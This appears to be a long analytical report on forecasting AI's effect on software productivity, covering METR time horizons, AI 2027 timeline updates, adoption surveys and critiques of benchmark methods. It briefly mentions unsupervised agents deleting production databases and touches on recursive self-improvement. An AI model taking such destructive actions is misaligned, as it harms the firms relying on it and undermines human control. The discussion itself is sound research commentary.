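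In his best-known forecast, made in March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and said it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. Seven months later, Greenblatt judged in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that AI hadn't reached 90% even at Anthropic. A minority of teams had reached that level, but AI was writing roughly half of the merged code across the company.

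The share of code written by AI kept rising. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic figure of 70% to 90% for January 2026. Microsoft's chief executive had given a far lower figure for his company, about 30%, in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and engineers there were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025. Amodei had predicted the direction correctly, but his timing was off by at least several months at his own company. In January 2026 he made a bolder forecast, that AI might do most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, a period that ends in January 2027.

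Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would not have predicted how much faster engineers would work. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. The same objection applies to the eightfold rise in output, and The Decoder (2026) calls the real productivity gain unclear. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gives reasons to think even these estimates are too high.

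AI companies' revenue has grown faster than optimists forecast, which is evidence against the view that they simply exaggerate AI's usefulness. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI 2027 forecast $18 billion for the leading company, slightly less than the roughly $20 billion OpenAI reached. Customers evidently found the products worth paying for sooner than the optimists expected. But they may be spending on things other than coding, or before they know what they are getting in return.

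Overall, forecasts of capability have been more accurate than forecasts of speedup. They are also easier to score, because forecasters can predict a published number, such as a benchmark result or a time horizon. Forecasters of speedup had to guess its present value as well as its future one.

### The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026

During 2026 the AI 2027 team moved away from deriving speedups from time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, still relied on them. It reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought horizons doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought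 an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about 6 months.

By August the group considered this a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate the speedup itself. They estimated how fast the amount by which the speedup exceeds 1 doubles, then extended that growth until it reached the level an automated coder would provide.

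The answers to METR's survey can illustrate the calculation, although they concern the value of people's work, not coding speed. The reported factor rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year, so its excess over 1 doubled every 6.9 months. Another year of the same growth would take the factor to about 4.3. The participants predicted only 2.5 for March 2027, so even people who report large gains may not expect them to compound at that rate.

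On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they infer that AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8).

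They consider that factor five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It is also a stronger claim than that employees are 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people's work. In August, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%. If METR is right, the group overestimated AI's effect on research in 2025 and then badly underestimated it in 2026.

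The update combines several ways of extending recent progress:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported speedups | Mid-2028 |

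The methods share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the full model and the extrapolation of research judgment both depend on the pace of progress in recent months. The full model gave a later date when the group also required it to match a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that others, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also revised their forecasts after METR's report, though many skeptics remain. Earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to greatly speed up progress.

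The new forecast assumes, in place of the old claim about longer tasks, that METR's estimates of the acceleration and AI's share of it are about right. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration, and at the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down.

The most disputable premise is that AI's research judgment will keep improving quickly. In the middle case of the group's filtered model, AI already matched a median human researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026, and it has to surpass the best researchers within about a year. In the spring, Greenblatt had found that this judgment was improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities, and he thought that at that rate AI was at least several years from matching the top experts.

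## The case that the trend cannot date productivity gains

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would expect forecasts of speedup to be less accurate than forecasts of capability. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed economies profoundly but over decades. People who share this view mostly accept that agents improved quickly, but deny that anyone can use that improvement to predict when work will go faster.

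In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, published an earlier forecast of AI's development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). But his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has since conceded.

### Capability, products and adoption

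Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a better model to an economic effect into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products on it, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example from coding in which the language model is the capability, an AI code editor is the product, and people who build simple apps with it are the early adopters.

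Each stage has its own speed limit. Users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while changes that require many organizations to act together are much harder to predict. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernizing are clear.

The argument requires the delay between capability and productivity gains to vary for reasons that METR's graph doesn't show. If productivity always rose three years after capability did, a forecaster could read a date off the graph and add three years. Air traffic control is therefore a better example for the argument than habits that change slowly.

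Interest in the original essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they had probably misunderstood the essay. The two expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a model's strength is not evidence for or against their view.

This makes the view hard to test. When the AI 2027 forecasters asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025, and they declined to give scenarios for later years, so nobody can score them as Epoch AI scored its survey respondents. But they did make one testable claim, that fast progress in capability would not bring a sudden jump in output. In September 2026, Narayanan argued that software had borne this out, because many teams had AI writing nearly all their code but were shipping only moderately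 faster. This supports the view, although "moderately" could cover a wide range of speedups.

### How fast developers adopted the tools

The obvious reply is that developers have not been slow to adopt coding tools. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026) collects three surveys, by DX, which sells measurements of developer productivity; JetBrains, which makes code editors; and DORA, a research program on software delivery. The most recent figure comes from *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developers at Microsoft. The table also includes two stricter measures: the earlier estimate from traces in GitHub projects and a figure from METR.

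| Group or material measured | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies (DX) | By March 2026 | 92.6% use AI coding tools at least monthly |
| Developers (JetBrains) | By March 2026 | 93% use them |
| Technology professionals (DORA) | 2025 | 90% use AI at work |
| 331 Microsoft developers | August 2026 | 89.1% say AI helps them "a lot" or "quite a bit" |
| Projects on GitHub | February 2026 | 22% to 29% have adopted an agent |
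| Commits on GitHub | February 2026 | About 4% are by Claude Code |

Electric motors spread far more slowly. The first central power stations opened around 1881, but by 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Coding agents became everyday products only in early 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into figures like these, because having access to a tool, or trying it, is different from relying on it. Almost a year after OpenAI added its first reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day. The table fits their warning, since the figure is above 90% for any use of AI coding tools but about 4% for one agent's share of the commits. The lower figures leave out a lot, because Claude Code is only one product and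 the search for traces missed some use. The Microsoft figure is probably too high for developers in general, because only 8.9% of the 4,000 people invited responded and the company builds AI tools.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea that people were adopting AI at unprecedented speed, but in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they call adoption in software engineering "exceptionally rapid". Demirer and colleagues also consider generative AI's rapid spread one of the features that distinguish it from earlier technologies. Slow adoption is therefore no longer a good reason to expect late gains in software, and the case now depends on what happens after developers have the tools.

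### Reorganizing around a new technology

Factories that installed electric motors often gained little from them at first. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a short paper about why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine, and arranged the machines around the shafts instead of in the order of the work.

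*New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* describes how many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, an arrangement called group drive. The bigger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. *The Productivity Paradox* dates that change to the 1910s and 1920s. Without shafts, owners could build single-story factories and lay out the machines to suit the flow of work. Someone in 1900 who knew exactly how good motors were would still have had to guess when owners would rebuild their factories.

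Choudhuri and colleagues think software engineering is now at the same point. A firm that gives its developers agents but keeps its old schedule of planning, review and release is like a factory that installed group drive.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why output can even appear to fall during such a change. A general-purpose technology requires other investments, such as new processes and skills. Many of these are intangible, and official statistics mostly miss them. While firms are making these investments, statisticians count the effort but not what it produces, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later, the investments pay off in goods that statisticians do count, and productivity growth looks higher than it is.

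For example, a hypothetical software team produces 100 units of finished work a month, then adopts an agent that makes its work 1.2 times as fast. The team also spends some of its time writing better tests, recording its coding standards and changing how it reviews code, which gradually makes the rest of its work faster.

| Stage | Time spent reorganizing | Speed of other work | Finished work per month |
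|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 0% | 1.0 | 100 |
| First months | 25% | 1.2 | 90 |
| Later months | 10% | 1.3 | 117 |
| After reorganizing | 0% | 1.5 | 150 |

The agent is the same in the last three rows, yet finished work first falls by 10% and then rises to 50% above where it started. A manager who looks only at finished work will think the agent is harmful in the first months. Later, they may credit the agent with the whole rise from 90 to 150, although much of it comes from the time spent reorganizing. Capability didn't change during that rise, so a graph of capability could not have shown when it would happen.

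The effect can be large. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the intangible investments that accompany computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 came out 15.9% higher than in the official figures. That result is for a whole economy and doesn't show how long a software firm would take to adjust. The J-curve is also hard to apply in practice because a useless tool lowers output too, so a firm in its first months of using a tool can't tell from output alone whether a gain is coming.

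Software teams may adjust faster than factories did, because they don't have to put up new buildings and a developer can start using an agent without waiting for the firm. METR found that many open-source developers started using Claude Code and Codex during 2025. A growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI.

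Developers have also begun to do some of the reorganizing themselves. About one in eight answers in the Microsoft survey described new work built around AI, such as setting standards for agents or directing them. New firms have no old process to replace, and Choudhuri and colleagues cite research that found startups built around AI have teams about 25% smaller than comparable startups. But a developer acting alone can't change how colleagues review code or when the firm releases it. When individual developers adopt AI, their tasks could therefore get shorter quickly, while the output of finished software takes much longer to increase.

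History is also a limited guide to a technology that can help with its own adoption. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that AI need not then follow the course of earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an agent can write the tests and documentation that a reorganized team needs. That is a good reason to doubt that software will take forty years, but it doesn't provide another estimate.

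### The steps that coding agents leave slow

Reorganizing helps only if it speeds up the steps that limit output. Chen and Stratton (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that production usually combines complementary tasks, so doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of another. A team that can write 20 changes a week with agents but review only 10 will ship only 10. In the latest version of their study, which covers 718 firms, code review is the step that limits the gain from agents.

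Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something for which people are accountable. AI has compressed the middle layer. They cite a 2019 paper that reviewed earlier studies and found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, the whole job would go between 1.1 and 2.6 times as fast. The upper figure would be a large gain, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even instant, perfect execution would now change little.

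They argue that better models will not compress the outer layers in the same way. Once a firm can hand a decision to AI, its competitors can too, and the firm then sets itself apart through the decisions that people still make. Software also keeps getting more complex, so there is always another decision to make. In the delivery layer, somebody has to understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it. Supervising agents is demanding. Simon Willison, a well-known developer, has said that it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

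Critics reply that agents can take over these slow steps as well. Demirer and colleagues' study found a large gap between code written and software released, but MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that they expect AI to be able to address the bottlenecks as it improves. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear a convincing reason why AI could not do any given thing a person does, including managing other AIs. If some task remains, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

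A similar exchange followed *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 forum post. The post accepts that coding agents have improved enormously and will probably beat most people's expectations again, but warns against concluding that AI can now automate much of software engineering. One obstacle is that important knowledge about a product exists only in employees' heads. A commenter replied that new employees lack this knowledge too, and firms still manage to teach them. The comparison is good, but it implies a delay, because new employees take time to learn a system.

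Better models do less to weaken the argument about accountability, because it concerns what people will permit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that norms, liability law and regulation can keep people in charge even if the technical obstacles disappear. They say their view is partly a recommendation, and a firm under competitive pressure may not follow it. They regard stories of unsupervised agents deleting production databases as rare exceptions, but they call the lack of data on poorly supervised use one of the most critical gaps in the evidence. If firms widely choose to check less, delivery could speed up sooner than they expect, with some loss of quality.

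In his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outdo the best human researchers in 2027, which might bring about such a discontinuity. In his September note, Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks would be enough to cause one, because he expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize but still essential.

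### Where the two views part

To get from METR's graph to a date on which a particular firm will work faster, a forecaster has to answer five questions:

1. **Is the trend sound?** The optimists need the growth to continue, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if it does.
2. **Does success on test problems transfer to real work?** A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test.
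3. **Do developers finish tasks sooner?** Instructions and checking can use up the time that an agent saves.
4. **Does faster coding become more finished software?** Optimists expect agents to take over review, testing and release. Skeptics expect people to remain the limit on at least some of those steps.
5. **Can anyone date the gain for a given setting?** Even a reliable average speedup may say little about a particular team, because code bases, review rules and the time needed to reorganize all differ.

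## Whether the exponential trend is sound

METR has little confidence in the individual points on its graph. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He does defend the slope, one doubling every six to seven months since 2019. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope. Errors that lengthen or shorten all the horizons by the same factor do not change the slope, so only errors that affect early and late models differently could distort the trend.

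### Few people have timed the long tasks

METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human completion times for 26 of them because it had no usable measurements. Success on long tasks mostly affects the horizons of recent models, so if METR's estimates are too high, recent horizons come out too long and growth looks too fast. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that this could distort the acceleration METR measured in 2025.

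Some of the estimates are clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* mentions a task that comes in two versions. METR's data put the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

Errors in the listed task times can bias the horizons even if they are as often too low as too high. Alexander Barry explains in METR's March note on its statistical choices that the tasks with the longest listed times are likely to have times that are too high, much as the top scorers in a noisy exam were probably a little lucky. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra random error to the listed times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to times with no error. The correction would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. It makes little difference for models before Claude Opus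 4.5, so the error could make the recent trend look steeper than it is.

The earlier rough check of the doubling time started from GPT-4's 3.6-minute horizon in November 2023. Repeating it with different horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the estimate could change.

| Error in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon | Corrected horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times too long | 80 minutes | 4.47 | 167 days |
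| Twice too long | 160 minutes | 5.47 | 137 days |
| None | 320 minutes | 6.47 | 116 days |
| Half the true length | 640 minutes | 7.47 | 100 days |

Even with a fourfold error, which is larger than Barry considers plausible, the horizon would have doubled in less than 196 days, the doubling time of the trend since 2019. But a twofold error would make the recent acceleration look much smaller.

The people METR timed are another possible source of error. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. (Witkin also calls the tasks contrived, which bears on whether success at them carries over to real work.) The objection to the sample is a good reason to distrust the absolute lengths of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would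 change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But if METR's professionals are uniformly faster than ordinary programmers, the slope of the trend stays the same.

If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would have underestimated the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. METR also makes tasks look too short by ignoring failed attempts, since someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. Counting those failures lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%, which roughly offsets the correction for noise.

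### The mix of tasks

No list of all software tasks exists from which METR could draw a random sample, so its staff have to choose which tasks to include. Their changes to the task suite in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new figure lies inside the old one's interval, but METR points out that this is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

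Kwa says in the January note that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that some selection bias is possible. If METR tends to pick the kinds of problems on which the next models will improve most, horizons will grow faster on its tasks than on software work in general.

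Because the suite has so few long tasks, a company could also raise its models' scores by accident. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its models on similar topics might raise their horizons on METR's graph a lot without making them much better at anything else.

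Something like this may have affected Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40% without the public tasks. According to METR, the drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to optimize a program or a model. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is good at optimization in general, so the scores are probably genuine, but progress on this one narrow type of work added almost five hours to its overall horizon.

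METR found similar exponential trends in domains beyond this suite, though the lengths of the horizons differed widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An optimist can therefore say with some confidence that horizons grow exponentially in many kinds of work, but their length and growth rate have to be measured separately for each.

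### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's fit assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept METR's formula for the log-odds but put human time through a flexible curve, *f*, whose shape the data determine:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · *f*(log₂ human time)

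Each AI has its own ability *a*, while *b* and *f* are the same for all of them. The curve can be steep or flat in different places, but it can never fall, so longer tasks can't be easier on average.

A second version lets each task be easier or harder than its length suggests, and lets related tasks share some of that difference. It also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task providing less information than independent attempts would. In METR's data, all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

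To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each version to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Both of their versions predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3, so a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon several times over. Much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 took place in this range. Of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4's November 2023 version and Claude Opus 4.5, about 3.1 lie between 3.6 and 30 minutes. The new method substantially changes the horizons of six AIs from this period and moves some of them outside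 METR's intervals.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that this is not a reason to discard almost half of the measured growth. They plotted the ability *a* of each AI, which depends on its results on all the tasks and not just those near its horizon. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's axis, the points matched METR's almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. In effect, METR had plotted ability and labeled it in minutes. The labels are unreliable for models of GPT-4's generation, but the abilities also rise steadily, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. For the strongest models, the straight and curved fits give nearly the same results.

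Forecasts of longer horizons are uncertain because METR's data end at 30-hour tasks, and nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with task length beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for an AI, horizons could grow from a week to a month within a few releases. If difficulty rises more steeply than it does for shorter tasks, the same rate of improvement would lengthen horizons much more slowly than before.

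*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that AI capability has no natural unit. A rise of one degree is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nothing guarantees that a doubling of the horizon, or ten points on a benchmark, is always the same improvement. On METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in computing before it.

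Lewis suggests that the trend is exponential because of how long tasks take people, rather than because of AI. The time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so an AI that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. This fits the share of METR's tasks that models complete, which rose linearly until about 2024 and then linearly at a faster rate. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of roughly six percentage points in that share.

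This is a good argument against reading METR's graph as evidence that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent. It is weaker against the case for large speedups, which depends on agents completing tasks that employers would otherwise pay someone to spend a day or a week on. Lewis agrees that time horizons make more sense as a measure of economic usefulness than of intelligence, but finds that they have been only loosely related to how much AI speeds up developers.

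### Near the top of the suite

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 16 months of progress, but Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after its predecessor.

The estimate also responds strangely to changes in the data. Barry found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. METR's curve treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, so a few such failures force the whole curve to become flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. With a weaker model, its many failures on long tasks would prevent this. Opus 4.6 had too few of those. The March note gives the effect of this and other changes:

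| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| No listed time above 8 hours | Between 10 and 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |
| Same slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

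Using the same slope for all models is especially reasonable because it gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. All the changes in the table shorten the horizon, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high, unless the effect of the failed human attempts offsets them. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. Even halving the estimate would delay a date projected from the trend by only one doubling time, or a little over four months.

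Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, which lets the benchmark measure more capable agents but makes it rely more on estimates of how long tasks take humans.

### Computing power and the test for acceleration

A time horizon does not measure cost. METR limits the tokens and time an agent may use, and checks afterward whether the agent had enough tokens. That is sensible for finding out what an agent can do, but it means that part of later models' lead may come from using more computing power on each task. This does little to weaken the claim that agents have become more capable. It matters more to a firm, which gains nothing from an agent that costs more than an engineer for the same task.

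The same problem comes up in Epoch AI's test of whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to curves that reach infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data before a cutoff, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. It used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line for that measure means steady exponential growth.

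Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data better than a single line on three measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not identify the cause of the acceleration, because within the same few months companies began using more computing power to run their models, doing more reinforcement learning, and training models to reason at length before answering.

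Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, where one straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. The benchmark limits attempts but not the computing power a model uses on each one, so the result does not show that the acceleration depends on letting agents use more resources. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of speed reliably.

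Lewis attributes the acceleration to the tests instead. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks, mostly single steps, with a collection of much longer ones. Suppose a model's success rate on single steps rises from 97% to 98%. Its score on the short tasks barely changes, but its success rate on a task that requires 20 steps in a row rises from 0.97²⁰ = 54% to 0.98²⁰ = 67%. A model that improves at a constant rate will therefore seem to improve faster once it gets past the short tasks, and the bend in 2024 comes at about that point. The original paper offers some support for this. When Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 changed by about 20%, and Lewis notes that the longer tasks alone give a steeper trend.

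The Capabilities Index may also have a break where newer benchmarks join older ones. The benchmarks added from 2024 onward separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and many of them test mathematics and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models excel. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark without such a break, shows no acceleration. Lewis rightly calls this evidence far from conclusive, since Epoch AI's explanation predicts the same pattern. If Lewis is right, the growth is still real, but comparing its speed before and after 2024 is a mistake.

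Newer evidence of acceleration comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, which is mostly after the bend that Lewis attributes to the join between old and new tests in 2024. That join can't easily account for a change that began in late 2025. But the estimate draws on the Capabilities Index, whose units Lewis disputes, and outsiders can't check it fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

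All three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's test focus on programming and mathematics or rely heavily on them, and answers in those fields are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that one of the open-ended tasks METR added in November required models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### What this means for forecasts

The improvement is large even allowing for the uncertainty in METR's estimates. The time horizon doubled every 166 days if measured from the top of GPT-4's confidence interval to the bottom of Claude Opus 4.5's, and every 85 days if measured between the opposite ends.

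The evidence supports neither a precise doubling time nor a precise current horizon, which matters most when forecasting dates. Kwa uses a horizon of 167 hours for a month of work, almost exactly five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Agents would reach it in February 2027 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, METR's figure for the period since 2024, but not until July 2028 if it doubled every 196 days, as in the trend since 2019. Even if the doubling time were known to be 131 days, uncertainty about the starting horizon would leave about nine months between the earliest and latest dates.

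Forecasts that allow the doubling time to shrink are even more fragile. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one parameter, how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050. There is very little data on that parameter.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to get. METR could publish which of its professionals attempted which tasks, so that others could check whether the stronger professionals got the harder tasks. It could also run old and new models with the same spending limit per task, which would show how much of the growth comes from extra computing power. To distinguish between Lewis's and Epoch AI's explanations of the 2024 acceleration, researchers would need a single test, designed as a whole, that is hard enough for today's models and easy enough for those of 2023.

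Measuring how long people take on long tasks would cost far more. If half of all attempts succeed, roughly the rate in the original study, getting three successful times for one 40-hour task would take six attempts, or about 240 hours of paid work. Ten such tasks would take about 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the human attempts in the original study. For tasks that take several weeks, timing one person may not be the right method. Cotra reports a colleague's proposal to use the calendar time a large team would need instead.

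## Whether passing a benchmark means usable work

A company could not tell from an agent's time horizon how much of its own work the agent could take over, even if METR had measured that horizon exactly. Since 2025, several studies have tried to measure how often agents produce work that passes a test but isn't usable.

### How benchmark tasks differ from a working day

METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer to the project can finish them. A developer at work more often starts from a vague request, relies on past conversations and unwritten knowledge, and asks a colleague when two requirements conflict. Kwa and colleagues add that real tasks often involve other people or programs, limited resources, conditions that change during the work, and a need for high reliability.

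To find out whether this matters, they scored all but the very short tasks in their suite on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or its environment changes. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, their success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If the same holds for real work, agents will be worse at it than their time horizons suggest but will improve at a similar pace.

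Every task in the analysis had automatic scoring, though, so even the messiest were tidy in that important respect. Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed attempts and saw that agents struggled most when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. The researchers don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks an agent would have to do to replace a software engineer.

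How long a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave agents a small set of issues from METR's own code, the ones on which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. A task that takes a maintainer an hour therefore corresponds to 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. The hypothetical agent described earlier, with a time horizon of one hour, would complete 10% to 22% of such tasks.

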